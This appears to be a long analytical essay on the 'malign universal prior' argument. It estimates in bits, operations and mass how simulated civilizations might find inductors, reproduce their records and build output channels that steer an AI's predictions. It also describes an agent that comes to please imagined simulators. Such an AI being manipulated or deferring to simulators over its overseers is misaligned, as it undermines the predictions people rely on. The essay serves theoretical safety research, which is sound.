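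In the deterministic case, the manipulators would need exact runs for the search as well as the final prediction. With $10^{15}$ histories to run, they could use at most $10^{54}$ operations for each, but simulating one year of the Earth's atmosphere atom by atom would take about $6 \times 10^{69}$ on the earlier assumptions. Christiano himself thought the literal version of rejection sampling was most likely intractable.

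### Studying civilizations in general

In his alternative, the inhabitants of his story spend billions of years on a very complex scientific project. They still run large numbers of historical simulations, but use them as data for a theory of how civilizations develop. They then use the theory to work out how common each kind of inductor is, without having to find the inductors one by one.

Christiano calls a billion billion years of work, by a civilization much more sophisticated than humanity, a tiny fraction of what his inhabitants could devote to the research. Suppose $10^{10}$ researchers work for $10^{18}$ years, each thinking at $10^{17}$ operations a second, Bostrom's upper figure for a human brain. They would use about $3 \times 10^{52}$ operations, or $3 \times 10^{-17}$ of the budget. That is 30 times as many operations as the brute-force search in the first row of the table, but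 the number need not grow a millionfold when inductors become a million times rarer, because a theory can rule out whole classes of universe at once.

A long research project also delays the manipulation. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, credits Abram Demski with noticing that a program may need many extra bits to point to a very late time in the manipulators' universe. Picking out an arbitrary second among $10^{17}$ takes about 56 bits, although a second with a round number takes far fewer. Manipulators who finish their research early have more moments to choose from.

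In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, the alignment theorist proposed the name "metacosmology" for a closely related science. Its researchers would study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the minds in those universes want, how many resources their civilizations command, and how they broadly develop. They would then use the answers to estimate how likely various kinds of simulation are. Kosoy had in mind people or AI systems who want to know whether they are in a simulation. She warned that the knowledge could be dangerous because simulators could use it for blackmail, and said that anyone who studied it should commit in advance not to give in.

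Her review of Xu's post illustrates how such a science might work. In its example, seven wizards summon an immensely intelligent being to save their world, and the being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid. It cannot predict what happens in any particular simple universe, because each is too complex, but it can estimate some statistics across all of them. These suggest that many civilizations would want to simulate exactly its situation. The being concludes that it is probably in such a simulation and sets out to please the simulators.

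The manipulators would do the same research from the other side, studying the inductors. Errors in the statistics would lose them only a few bits, so aggregate knowledge is good enough for deciding which languages, sensors and decisions to concentrate on, but it can't supply the record itself. The manipulators could know that one civilization in a million bases its prior on Turing machines without knowing the 8 million bits that one of those civilizations has recorded. If the target really conditions a universal prior on its data, metacosmology replaces only the search, and the manipulators still have to run an accurate simulation. If the target merely reasons about the prior and cannot check the history exactly, plausible statistics may be all they need.

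An inductor's builders could try to make the crucial facts impossible to predict statistically. Xu discusses a proposal to choose the programming language at random, for instance by making it depend on very precise historical data. Suppose the builders pick one of a billion languages this way, and only one of them gives the manipulators' universe a short description. The manipulators can't use metacosmology to predict which language it will be, so they have a one in a billion chance of benefiting, a loss of about 30 bits. Xu notes that the defence assumes that no civilization can simulate the precise history with few resources, and that civilizations favoured by different languages do not coordinate.

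### Adversaria and Predictoria

Wyeth illustrates the argument with two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, an agent uses the universal prior to make predictions. Adversaria is another simple, computable universe, whose civilization simulates many universes from the viewpoint of important decision makers and alters each simulation just after an important decision. The agent in Predictoria may therefore act to avoid whatever it thinks the simulators would punish.

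Wyeth at first rejected the argument because he thought Adversaria had no advantage. Any program that predicts the agent's observations has to specify where in Predictoria the agent is, and one that goes through Adversaria has to specify Adversaria as well. He changed his mind because Adversaria's civilization would simulate only decision makers, whereas the universal prior gives no more weight to their observations than to those from inside a star or a random cloud of dust.

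Suppose Predictoria has $10^{24}$ places where observations could come from, and only $10^4$ of them are inductors making decisions. Picking out one place then takes about 80 bits from the full list and 13 bits from the short one. The intended model has to include the longer address in its text, but Adversaria's program needs only the shorter one, because its inhabitants compile the short list while the program runs. This saves about 67 bits of program length but requires more computation. The argument then depends on whether those 67 bits are enough to describe Adversaria. Wyeth is unsure, but thinks that the saving can't be much larger than the description. Adversaria's physics fills its universe with intelligent life, so a program that contains that physics needs few extra bits to specify intelligence, and could then use intelligence to pick out the right planet in Predictoria.

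In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai describes a version in which both universes have the same laws but different starting conditions. Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once, each something like a physical reconstruction of the planet with hidden nanobots to influence crucial events. A program that points to one of these copies is about as long as one that points to the real planet, so the trillion copies together outweigh the real planet. This works only if pointing to a copy takes no more bits than pointing to the original.

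Physical reconstruction is also very resource-intensive. A trillion planets is 100 times as many planet-sized objects as the worked civilization owns. Wei Dai's simulators can stop each copy soon after intervening and reuse its resources for a new one, so the worked civilization might manage with 100 successive rounds of $10^{10}$ copies if it gave up all its computers to make them.

According to Wyeth, the threat to Predictoria should eventually fade. A program also has to specify the moment of intervention, and only so many moments have short descriptions, so these become rarer as time passes. An agent that has lived through many of them without interference learns that it is probably not in this kind of simulation. But it learns this slowly and might worry for many years.

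Wyeth lists obstacles to the research. Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria must run far more simulations to include it. Adversaria may also have to coordinate with rivals that are trying the same thing, and civilizations in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

### Inductors that the manipulators cannot run

As nostalgebraist objected, the manipulators cannot simulate anyone who uses the true universal prior, because no program can compute it. Their search can find only inductors that use a computable substitute. But the manipulators' program influences the true prior, and nobody has shown that it influences the substitute too.

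Some substitutes would include them. One of his readers described a simple approximation that runs the first $N$ programs for $N$ steps each, with $N$ as large as the available computing allows. The worked civilization's program needs at least $10^{69}$ steps, so any smaller $N$ excludes it. Even at Xu's estimate of 128 bits, an inductor that gave every program of that length enough time would have to run about $3 \times 10^{38}$ programs, for a total of $3 \times 10^{107}$ operations. That is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ of the most the observable universe could have computed since the Big Bang under Lloyd's limit.

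The manipulators fall short of that by a factor of $3 \times 10^{38}$, so they can't run such an inductor to find out what it will do. The reply to nostalgebraist is that they don't need to run it, because understanding an algorithm can take much less computing than running it. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $10^{100}$ one at a time would never finish on any physical computer, but anyone who knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ can write down the answer. Readers offered other examples, such as chess programs that choose good moves while treating the replies deeper in the game as random.

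Nostalgebraist answered that approximations are not always harmless, because in some physical systems a tiny effect changes the overall behaviour. For example, a theory that ignores the thin layer of slowed air next to an aircraft's wing gets the whole flow wrong. The manipulators' model of the inductor contains a model of the manipulators, which contains a cruder model of the inductor, and the errors might grow at each level instead of shrinking.

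One reader suggested a remedy based on reflective oracles, which Christiano worked on. These oracles give consistent probabilities for what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle. Another reader objected that if the manipulators react against whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is random noise, just as the only stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. The first replied that many situations are different. If only two of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent, for example, the oracle's answer conveys 99 bits. Neither modeled the actual case mathematically, and both thought that settling the question would require doing so.

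The reply refutes the claim that the search is impossible in principle. To choose a target, the manipulators need to know only that the inductor uses a favourable language, runs programs for long enough and has predicted well so far. They can know this without running the inductor, and their plan doesn't depend on the exact weights. The reply is weaker on how they choose what to write at the decisive moment. For that, as nostalgebraist says, they have to forecast a world that their simulation may not have reached, probably over a very long period. Examples from chess and arithmetic don't show that they could.

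The computing requirement also makes targets rarer. A civilization like the one in Bostrom's estimate, whose entire mental history takes $10^{36}$ operations, is very unlikely to have a machine that performs $10^{107}$. An inductor that runs the manipulators' program can exist only where computing is extraordinarily plentiful, so the neuron-level histories in the table would contain almost none. Those histories could contain inductors that reason about the universal prior without running its programs.

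Kosoy and Christiano discussed inductors of this kind after her review. Christiano had argued that an inductor that finds and runs a program much smarter than itself is using its resources badly. Kosoy answered that it doesn't need to run the program, because it can infer from metacosmology what the manipulators would do. He agreed that this was better but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world, since the inductor could apply the manipulators' lessons directly instead of working out what they would say. If designers generally take his advice, these inductors will also be rare, and the manipulators will have to search further down the table to find them.

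## Building an output channel that an outside program would read

Even a perfect copy of a target's record is useless to the manipulators until they write it where the inductor's program will read it. That program has two parts. One computes the manipulators' universe, and the other, the output rule, turns some feature of that universe into a series of bits. The manipulators can study the first part by doing physics, but the output rule leaves no trace in their universe.

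A reader of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked what counts as the output of a simulated universe, such as the final state of the grid or every state from start to finish. Xu answered that all of these do. The prior pairs every computable universe with every computable way of reading it, and distinguishes the pairings only by length. The same civilization therefore exists in a huge number of programs that differ only in their output rules. Anything it builds changes the output of the programs whose rules read it.

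Cohen describes the same problem with a Turing machine that has several tapes. The machine calculates on work tapes and prints its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can write to but never read back. The manipulators are patterns on the work tapes. Nothing there depends on the contents of the output tape, so they can't find out by experiment what their universe has printed, or whether it has printed anything.

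### Ranking the possible rules

Christiano's procedure starts from a complete theory of the manipulators' physics, including the starting conditions. He thinks humanity will probably have one for its own universe within a billion years. For each formal language in which this theory is short, the manipulators list the possible rules for extracting a series of bits from their universe and weight each rule according to its length. Then they take control of the features that the shortest rules read.

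In a cellular automaton (a grid world like the Game of Life), an output rule has to name a cell, a starting time and an interval between readings. If the automaton begins with one live cell and all the others dead, naming that cell takes almost no text, while naming a cell a trillion columns away takes more. Xu similarly reasons that, in the Game of Life, a rule that samples a cell from the starting pattern is simpler than one that samples some other cell, and a rule that reports the cell's state directly is simpler than one that reverses it. The inhabitants should therefore try to control the region where their universe began.

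Each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight, so a few channels may be enough. Suppose, with invented lengths, that one rule adds 20 bits to the program, two add 22 bits each, one adds 25, and a thousand others add 40 each. The four short rules then have more than 99.9% of the total weight. A few channels are enough only if long rules are not too numerous. A million rules of 40 bits would together weigh about as much as one of 20 bits, and nobody knows how fast the number of workable rules grows with length.

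The manipulators can serve many rules at once, as long as the rules read different features. But suppose one rule reads a certain cell every 1,000 ticks and another reads the same cell every 2,000 ticks, both from the same start. At tick 2,000 the cell has to hold the third bit of the message for the first rule and the second bit for the other. Christiano originally suggested choosing between conflicting channels at random, in proportion to their probability. If the first rule has twice the weight of the second, this preserves five ninths of their combined weight, whereas always serving the first rule preserves two thirds, a difference of only about a quarter of a bit. Christiano later agreed that a civilization with a good understanding of its situation would do better to concentrate on the single best set of compatible channels.

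### Physical constructions

In a universe with physics as rich as ours, Christiano's candidates for short rules mostly pick out extremes. A program might read the highest-energy events, the largest structures, or the most common pattern of some kind. He suggests that the manipulators could run particle experiments at energies that never occur naturally, arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a code, send signals out to infinity, or build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same data. They could also shape the distribution of matter when their universe comes apart, so that a program can read the message from what remains.

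He doesn't estimate the resources these projects would take, but he expects many of them to take extremely little. For a rough scale based on the actual universe, suppose the message is Xu's megabyte, or 8 million bits, and the manipulators write it with one proton per bit, using two slightly different energies for 0 and 1.

The most energetic cosmic ray on record carried about 50 joules. At 100 joules per proton, the whole message needs $8 \times 10^8$ joules, or about 220 kilowatt-hours before losses. If the accelerator gains 30 million volts per metre, roughly the figure in current designs for long straight colliders, it has to be about 20 billion kilometres long, or 140 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If we arbitrarily assume one tonne of equipment per metre, it would weigh $2 \times 10^{16}$ kilograms, a few billionths of the Earth's mass. That is a negligible amount of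 material for a civilization with $10^{10}$ planet-sized computers.

The channel needs far more energy if the rule ranks whole events instead of single particles. The first merger of two black holes that physicists detected, in 2015, radiated about three times the mass of the Sun as gravitational waves. Matching that for each of 8 million bits would take the mass of about 24 million Suns, and mergers of the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies release far more energy than the 2015 merger did.

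A code made of star-sized clumps would also take a lot of resources. If half of the 8 million positions hold a clump, the pattern needs the mass of 4 million Suns. That is about 130 times the mass of all the computers of the civilization in the worked example, if each computer weighs as much as the Earth. The manipulators would have to move about 0.004% of the Milky Way's existing stars into place.

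A quadrillion one-kilogram cameras would weigh less than a billionth as much as the Earth. Building them would help the manipulators if a program's rule is to search for cameras and then choose one. If the manipulators' universe already contained $10^{10}$ other cameras, 99.999% of all its cameras would show the manipulators' data. The program would not need text to single out one device, because nearly any camera it chose would show that data.

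The manipulators don't have to build the channels that need millions of stars. If the remaining channels hold only 1% of the weight of all the channels they could control in principle, using only those loses 6.6 bits. Computing the signals also takes few of the operations available to them. Even if they spent $10^{20}$ operations on each bit and sent the megabyte through a million separate channels, they would use about $8 \times 10^{32}$ operations, or roughly $10^{-36}$ of the total.

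Precision matters more, because a channel has to carry the whole message without a single error and without interference from natural events that the same rule would read. Christiano expects the necessary machinery to be incredibly complex. A civilization can test whether it produced the physical pattern it intended, but not whether that pattern corresponds to any rule.

### Channels out of reach

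Some short rules read features that no inhabitant can influence. Xu points out that most of the universe is too far away for humanity's signals ever to reach, so many simple ways of sampling the universe may be permanently beyond human control. The same could be true of every civilization.

Time is a more general obstacle. The simplest rule for a Game of Life universe may be to sample a cell from the first tick onward, but intelligent life takes a long time to evolve. By then the program has printed many bits that nobody chose, and the inductor has discarded it unless those bits happen to match the target's record. Christiano's answer, which Xu repeats, is that the intended model has the same problem, because it can't start reading a camera at the beginning of the universe and so also needs a rule for when to start. Specifying a very long wait need not make the program much longer if the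 wait is a round number of steps.

A late start helps only if it comes while the civilization still controls its surroundings. Suppose the manipulators' universe is as old as ours, about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, and they keep control for the next $10^{17}$ seconds. If the round starting times are powers of two in some natural unit, there is about one chance in three that one falls in that period, because the universe's age will grow by only a quarter. Other round numbers give them more chances, and they could leave behind automatic transmitters that switch on at later starting times.

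A rule can also wait for an event instead of a time. In one of Christiano's examples, the program treats the value of some field at a particular spot as special. The manipulators find that spot and use enormous energy to force the field there through a starting sequence that nature would never produce. Suppose the starting signal is the first 400 binary digits of pi, which a short program can compute. If the field otherwise varied at random and the program checked it $10^{60}$ times, roughly once per Planck time since the Big Bang, the chance of a false start would be less than one in $10^{60}$. Specifying the signal makes the program longer, which lowers its weight, but the program outputs nothing until somebody sends the signal.

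The other obstacle Xu lists is speed. A rule might read a cell at every tick, and a computer made of Game of Life patterns is far too slow to simulate the Earth and supply the next bit each time. Xu proposes computing the whole message in advance and broadcasting it later. Storing the message is easy, since a megabyte is tiny and even the year of video in the earlier example takes about four terabytes.

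Broadcasting may still be impossible, because a machine that can set a cell to any chosen value on every tick might not exist. In the actual universe, the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can change a physical quantity. The shortest pulses of light that physicists have made last about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ seconds, so a rule that sampled a point once per Planck time would take about $10^{27}$ readings during one pulse. The manipulators would then use the simplest rule they can keep up with, such as one that samples the point every $2^{100}$ Planck times. A round interval like that takes little text to write, although the rule is still longer than one that reads every moment.

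### Cohen's objection that the rule is unknowable

Cohen accepts that civilizations could arise in short programs, but he thinks their effort would be useless without evidence about the output rule.

Cohen's example is a Turing machine with ten internal states, two binary work tapes and a binary input tape. At any step the machine is in one of $10 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 80$ situations, and in each it writes a 0, a 1 or nothing on the output tape. Even if the inhabitants have worked out everything else about the machine, there are still $3^{80}$ possible output rules, about $10^{38}$, all equally likely. If they guess one and act on it, they lose about 127 bits on average. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no strategy for guessing a random quantity can beat its entropy. Cohen compares building a beacon to assuming that whichever internal state matters most to the inhabitants'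 physics also matters most to the output.

He also pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0. If the manipulators want the next bit to be a 1, no action seems to make a 1 more likely than a 0. Christiano agreed that they cannot change the overall proportion of ones, but said their aim is to make a particular record continue with a 1.

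Suppose the target has recorded 0110 and the manipulators write 01101. A program that reads their signal directly prints 01101, which fits the record and predicts a 1. A program that flips each bit prints 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so the inductor has already ruled it out and it can't contribute a prediction of 0. Not knowing whether the bits will be flipped halves the manipulators' weight, a loss of one bit, and Christiano adds that the same symmetry halves the weight of the intended model.

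The number $3^{80}$ also counts the wrong set of rules, because none of those 80-part rules prints what a particular camera sees. In the Game of Life, a camera's data might be the magnetization of a patch on a moving hard drive, which is itself a pattern of enormous numbers of cells. A program that reads it needs many more states, and so does any program that reads a beacon. The comparison is therefore between longer rules that differ in length and weight. Christiano supposed, with figures that he called arbitrary, that one in $2^{1000}$ of all such rules reads a given camera and one in $2^{600}$ reads the highest-energy events in the universe. Any particular program would then almost certainly not read the manipulators' channel, but that channel would still have $2^{400}$ times the weight of the camera.

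Cohen is right that manipulators who must guess the output rule can never get more weight than the prior gives to the rules they target. But the same limit applies to the intended model, so the manipulators only need rules shorter than the camera's. Cohen granted that some output rules add fewer states than others. He later said he had not been quite right to call the inhabitants completely ignorant, since writing a certain 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world makes that string slightly more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them extremely imprecise control.

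His other argument is that the output would be hard to control. Suppose the manipulators assume that their program already has a large weight, because only then would their efforts matter. A program with a large weight is probably one of the simplest that print its output. If the output came from a simple part of their universe, a much simpler program could have printed the same thing. They should therefore expect the output to reflect the most complex features of their world, such as the development of their society. They couldn't manipulate these by sending a small team to a remote site. If one person in a thousand wanted to manipulate the output, that person would have to persuade the other 999 to change things they all care about, without knowing which changes would have the desired effect.

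This inference holds for channels that have been printing for some time before the manipulators act, but Christiano is thinking of channels that have not started yet, just as a program that reads a camera prints nothing until someone has built the camera. A plain location can then produce complicated output because a civilization writes complicated data there. A simpler program without the civilization would find nothing there to print. The civilization has to build a machine at one site and lose whatever value the site had for its inhabitants. That loss might not be trivial if everyone knows the place is special. Christiano and Cohen both expect that such places could acquire religious significance, and Cohen notes that other inhabitants might want them.

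Christiano sees one real disadvantage for the manipulators. They come later in history than an ordinary camera on a young planet, and their universe contains many more interesting things by then, so a rule like "find an interesting structure and read it" is more likely to pick out something else. He thinks they still have an overwhelming advantage if they devote a larger fraction of their universe, and a much larger fraction of their history, to the project than the inductor's universe devotes to cameras.

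Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inductor's camera is one of $10^{10}$ interesting structures on its planet, and that the manipulators' universe has $10^{22}$. If the manipulators build $10^{15}$ copies of their message, the copies make up one in $10^7$ of the interesting structures in their universe, which beats the camera's share by a factor of 1,000, or 10 bits. With $10^9$ copies, they make up one in $10^{13}$ and lose by the same factor. On this criterion, the resources needed for an output channel grow in proportion to how interesting the rest of the universe is, because the program could pick any of the other structures instead. The manipulators would need far fewer resources if the program looked for one extreme feature, such as the highest energy.

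### Cohen's estimates in bits

Cohen then argued instead that a program could make the anthropic update directly, with no civilization inside it. It would run through possible universes, find the data streams that important decisions depend on, and print one of them with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior. Because the program contains no one with goals, it never deviates from that stream. If it is shorter than the manipulators' program, it gets most of the weight, and the inductor's predictions stay free of manipulation.

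He gave rough estimates for both programs. The ranges are 50% intervals for what his own estimate would be after an hour's further thought.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| The civilization guesses correctly which output it controls | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| It decides to print important data streams | 15 | 8 to 35 |
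| It decides on a deliberate deviation | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **Total for the manipulators** | **96** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | 18 to 100 |

The manipulators are 66 bits behind the direct program, so they have about one part in $7 \times 10^{19}$ of its weight. Cohen said that his ranges were fairly correlated, so it makes sense to compare the low ends with each other and the high ends with each other. The manipulators lose both comparisons, needing 47 bits against the direct program's 18 at the low ends and 277 against 100 at the high ends.

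The direct program matters so much because, without it, the manipulators might easily beat the intended model. In the invented numbers for Predictoria, picking out one place takes 80 bits from the full list and 13 bits from the list of important inductors. The manipulators' program then needs $96 + 13 = 109$ bits. The intended model needs the 80-bit address, perhaps 18 bits for a universe with life in it, and a rule for reading the camera. If that rule is longer than 11 bits, which seems certain for data on a hard drive, the intended model is longer than the manipulators' program. The direct program is shorter than both, at only 43 bits.

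Christiano doubted that such a short program could make the anthropic update. He originally argued that writing a universal prior as a program within itself requires an interpreter for the whole language, and that even simple interpreters of this kind are far longer than the simplest universes. Cohen replied that the manipulators face the same overhead. He thought universes that organize themselves into simple computations were at least as common as universes that organize themselves into simple life.

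Christiano's main answer was to give the manipulators a search program too. The program could scan many possible universes for some pattern that a civilization is able to engineer, and read its output from there, instead of simulating one universe whose output rule the civilization would have to guess. This replaces the first three rows of the table. He thought it extremely likely that the easiest pattern a civilization could build has a shorter description than "a prediction worth influencing". For every version of Cohen's program he could think of, he saw an obviously simpler counterpart that a sophisticated civilization could exploit.

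Cohen agreed that a search would save the manipulators a significant number of bits. He also lowered his estimate for the third row from 40 to 25, with a range of 15 to 60, after Christiano asked whether the row referred to the simplest channel that an advanced civilization can control. The new estimate brings the manipulators' total to 81 bits and leaves them 51 bits behind.

But he thought that a search for beacons would need more text than Christiano supposed. If a civilization puts up many beacons, the program needs a way to combine them or decide which one takes precedence, and then a way to turn a physical pattern into bits. A broad category can also be harder to specify than a narrow one it contains. "Primes" is probably easier to specify than "numbers with fewer than six factors," which includes all the primes. His first guess was that the two searches differ by 8 to 15 bits at most.

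The outcome depends on how much of this one accepts. The last two rows of the table below combine Cohen's numbers with Christiano's suggestion, assuming that the program that searches for beacons is 8 to 15 bits shorter than the 30-bit direct program.

| What the manipulators' program has to specify | Bits | Compared with the direct program's 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's original five steps | 96 | 66 behind |
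| The same steps with his revised third estimate | 81 | 51 behind |
| A search for beacons, plus his last two steps | 35 to 42 | 5 to 12 behind |
| A search for beacons, plus the deliberate deviation alone | 20 to 27 | 3 to 10 ahead |

The last row follows from another of Christiano's points. If the program looks for a pattern that almost nobody would build for any other reason, every civilization it finds has already chosen to take part, so the program doesn't need 15 bits to specify that choice. He also questioned the 15-bit figure. Together with the 5 bits for deviating, it implies that only one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

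Cohen had counted the deviation separately because he expected 31 out of 32 civilizations that control their output to do so for survival, fearing that whoever runs their universe will stop the program after a wrong bit. Christiano considered that fear a mistake, since a program's output counts in the prior even if nobody runs it.

None of these figures comes from a calculation, and a difference of 10 bits would change the outcome in the bottom two rows. The exchange does narrow the dispute to the relative length of two search programs that nobody has written. Knowledge of the exact output rule is no longer the main issue, because a program that searches for beacons finds part of that rule itself.

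### Sixteen bytes for the Game of Life

Xu's estimate of about 16 bytes (128 bits) covers only the equivalent of Cohen's first three steps. Its parts add up to 14 bytes (112 bits) before rounding, compared with 76 bits for Cohen. The two estimates differ even more in how they divide the total.

| | Xu | Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| A universe that produces a civilization | 96 bits | 18 bits |
| An output rule that the civilization controls | at most 16 bits | 58 bits, later 43 |

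Much of the difference in the first row comes from the starting pattern. Xu's 8 bytes for it are right if exactly one of the $2^{64}$ possible patterns leads to intelligent life. If one pattern in 1,000 does, the successful programs together lose only 10 bits, because their weights add up. Cohen's 18 bits make sense if life arises from a large share of random starting conditions. They also fit Christiano's expectation that Turing machines with only two to four states can produce universes hospitable to life. Among standard machines with one tape and two symbols, picking out one with two states takes about 14 bits, one with three takes about 24, and one with four takes about 35. One with 22 states, the number in Christiano's story about the simulated civilization, would take about 287 bits.

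Xu estimates 2 bytes (16 bits) for the output rule, assuming that the cell takes almost no information to specify and that some large interval has a short description. This estimate does not account for the chance that the inhabitants write to the wrong cell or at the wrong interval. The omission hardly matters if they can write to every cell near the origin at every round-number interval. If they have to choose one combination out of a million equally short ones, correcting for it adds 20 bits and brings the rule to 36 bits, not far below Cohen's revised 43.

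The two totals don't share a baseline either. Cohen left out the bits that any program needs to do something more interesting than print a string of zeros, and said to add the same unknown number to both the first step and the direct program. Xu's figure is the length of a whole program in whichever language makes the Game of Life shortest. An inductor with a less convenient language might need the 96-byte version of the game instead of the 4 bytes Xu counts. That alone would add 736 bits, more than any other item in either estimate, though Xu's upper limit allows for it.

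Xu compared the 16 bytes with the million or so bytes of information in the inductor's observations, which seems to leave the manipulators a lot of room. A reader objected that the manipulators compete with the shortest true explanation of the observations, not with the raw data. Xu replied that a megabyte was meant to be the length of the shortest description. Even so, most of that length may be noise that both programs have to print, so the manipulators' actual room is the difference in length between the text needed to find a camera and the text needed to find a beacon.

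## What share of its resources the civilization would spend

The resources described so far are measured in operations for research and simulation, and in kilograms and joules for the output channels. To add them up, the civilization in the worked example has to count each one as a share of what it owns. Metal in an accelerator can't also be part of a computer, so the fairest way to count a physical project is by its mass, as a share of the total mass of the civilization's $10^{10}$ computers. If each computer weighs as much as the Earth, they total $6 \times 10^{34}$ kilograms.

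### The ledger

| Item | Assumption | Share of resources | How often they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory of civilizations, to find targets | $10^{10}$ researchers thinking for $10^{18}$ years each | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | once |
| Building a channel | the 20-billion-kilometre accelerator | $3 \times 10^{-19}$ | once |
| Maintaining the channel | 1% of its mass lost and replaced every year for 3 billion years | $10^{-11}$ | continuously |
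| Keeping sites clear | 1,000 sites, each displacing one planet-sized computer | $10^{-7}$ | continuously |
| Simulating the target's world, neuron by neuron | $10^{36}$ operations | $10^{-33}$ | for each target |
| Computing the signals | $8 \times 10^{32}$ operations | $10^{-36}$ | for each target |

These entries add up to about one ten-millionth of the civilization's resources, nearly all of it for the sites. The figure of 1,000 sites is invented and probably too high, since a channel may need only a small machine at one spot. Maintenance, the next largest entry, is 10,000 times smaller, even if the manipulators recycle nothing. They have to keep the channel in repair for a very long time, because they never get feedback showing that they can stop. Christiano expects them to continue indefinitely.

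The first entry depends on understanding a prior well enough to control it taking much less computing than using it, an assumption nostalgebraist questioned in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The ledger also leaves out the work of finding a complete theory of physics, which the civilization would presumably want anyway.

If a neuron-level simulation loses too many bits, the manipulators might need to simulate a city atom by atom instead. That would take $3 \times 10^{-6}$ of the budget for a single target, 30 times as much as everything in the table combined.

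### Fixed costs and costs per target

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls the computing "a relatively fixed cost", and Christiano said that the manipulators can run it once and broadcast the result on many channels. Let $F$ be the share of resources they spend once and $c$ the share they spend on each target. With $n$ targets, the average share per target is

$$\frac{F + nc}{n} = \frac{F}{n} + c.$$

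The first term shrinks as the number of targets grows, but the second stays the same. How much the manipulators save by adding targets therefore depends on which costs are fixed.

The computing needed to find targets could be fixed or could grow with the number of targets. If the civilization searches by brute force, running $10^{12}$ histories for each one it keeps, every target takes another $10^{48}$ operations. A theory of civilizations takes $3 \times 10^{52}$ operations however many targets there are, so it takes less computing than brute force beyond about 30,000 targets. If each history takes a million times as much computing as Bostrom's figure, the theory takes less even for one target.

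The civilization has to spend resources reproducing the record for each target, or at least for each world. The builders of an inductor may use it for many decisions, but one accurate history of their world supplies the record for all of them.

| Targets in separate worlds | Average share per target, neuron-level simulation | Total share, atom-level simulation of a city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
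| 1,000 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-13}$ | three times the whole budget |

Adding targets works well in the middle column, where the average would keep falling until the manipulators had about $10^{26}$ targets. It hardly helps in the last column, where the average stays near $3 \times 10^{-6}$, so the civilization runs out of computing at about 330,000 targets.

Both columns also omit a loss of weight. A channel can carry only one stream at a time, so manipulators who serve 1,000 targets must divide their weight among them and lose about 10 bits at each. They can do this only if they have weight to spare. With a 30-bit lead over the intended model, they would still be 20 bits ahead at each target.

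Since the manipulators have to divide their weight anyway, they may as well pick one target at random and reproduce only that one. The chance events that determine the pick differ between programs, so the programs together cover all 1,000 targets, while the civilization inside each one runs a single simulation. Even with atom-level simulations of a city, each civilization then spends about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ of its resources instead of 0.3%. If the laws of the manipulators' universe are deterministic, every run of it picks the same target, and this saving disappears.

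### Why the share could stay small

Christiano and Xu both expect the share to be small, mainly because few sites matter. Christiano wrote that the manipulators need to influence only the few simplest regions of their universe, so they keep control of nearly everything else. Xu adds that very small regions of space may be enough for most of the attainable influence, because weight falls exponentially with complexity.

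Suppose a civilization could control one channel whose rule takes 20 bits, one that takes 21, one that takes 22, and so on, and each channel displaced one planet-sized computer. The ten with the shortest rules would carry 99.9% of the total weight and take $10^{-9}$ of the civilization's resources. All the others would add about a thousandth of a bit, however many computers they displaced.

The result is less clear-cut if there are many long rules. Suppose the number of channels doubles with each extra bit, with two of 21 bits, four of 22 bits and so on, and every length carries the same total weight. To control the first 27 lengths, the manipulators would need about 134 million planets, or 1.3% of their resources. They would get 27 times as much weight as from the first planet alone, a gain of less than 5 bits. Even here, they get most of their influence from a tiny share of their resources,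 unless the contest with the intended model is so close that 5 bits decide it.

Spending matters more if the program picks at random from the interesting structures in a universe. Each doubling of the number of copies of the message then gains a full bit, until the copies outnumber everything else. If there were $10^{22}$ other interesting structures, an invented figure, the manipulators could match that number with one-kilogram copies that together weigh 0.2% as much as the Earth, or $2 \times 10^{-13}$ of their resources. They would need far more matter if the program ignored anything smaller than a star.

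Christiano gives another reason to expect little waste. Before the manipulators have to commit, they have plenty of time to simulate other civilizations and learn how much influence they could win. If there is too little, they can stop before they build anything, having spent the $3 \times 10^{-17}$ on research.

### What the same computing is worth at home

X4vier suspected that the inhabitants would rather spend their computing on happy copies of themselves than on manipulating the prior. Xu makes a stronger objection, that the civilization might value the other uses of its resources enough not to try at all.

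Even a tiny share of the civilization's resources is a large amount of computing. One ten-millionth of $10^{69}$ operations is $10^{62}$. At Bostrom's upper figure of $10^{17}$ operations a second for a human brain, a 50-year life takes about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so the manipulators give up the equivalent of $7 \times 10^{35}$ human lifetimes. Keeping a single planet-sized site clear means giving up the equivalent of $7 \times 10^{32}$ lifetimes.

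Whether this is a lot to give up depends on how the civilization values resources it already has in abundance. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it as the last, giving up one ten-millionth loses it about one seven-millionth of the value of a doubling, which it would hardly notice. But if it wants as many happy lives as possible and counts each one equally, the small size of the share doesn't matter. It loses $7 \times 10^{35}$ lives whether it can perform $10^{69}$ operations or $10^{75}$, and should make the attempt only if it expects to bring about more lives than that elsewhere. X4vier's example of happy copies suggests values of the second kind, while Christiano's reference to a tiny fraction of resources fits the first better.

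The civilization doesn't need to be unanimous. If one inhabitant in 1,000 cares about influencing other universes, and these inhabitants own a thousandth of the computers, they could cover the whole cost with a ten-thousandth of their wealth. But the other inhabitants might refuse to give up the sites.

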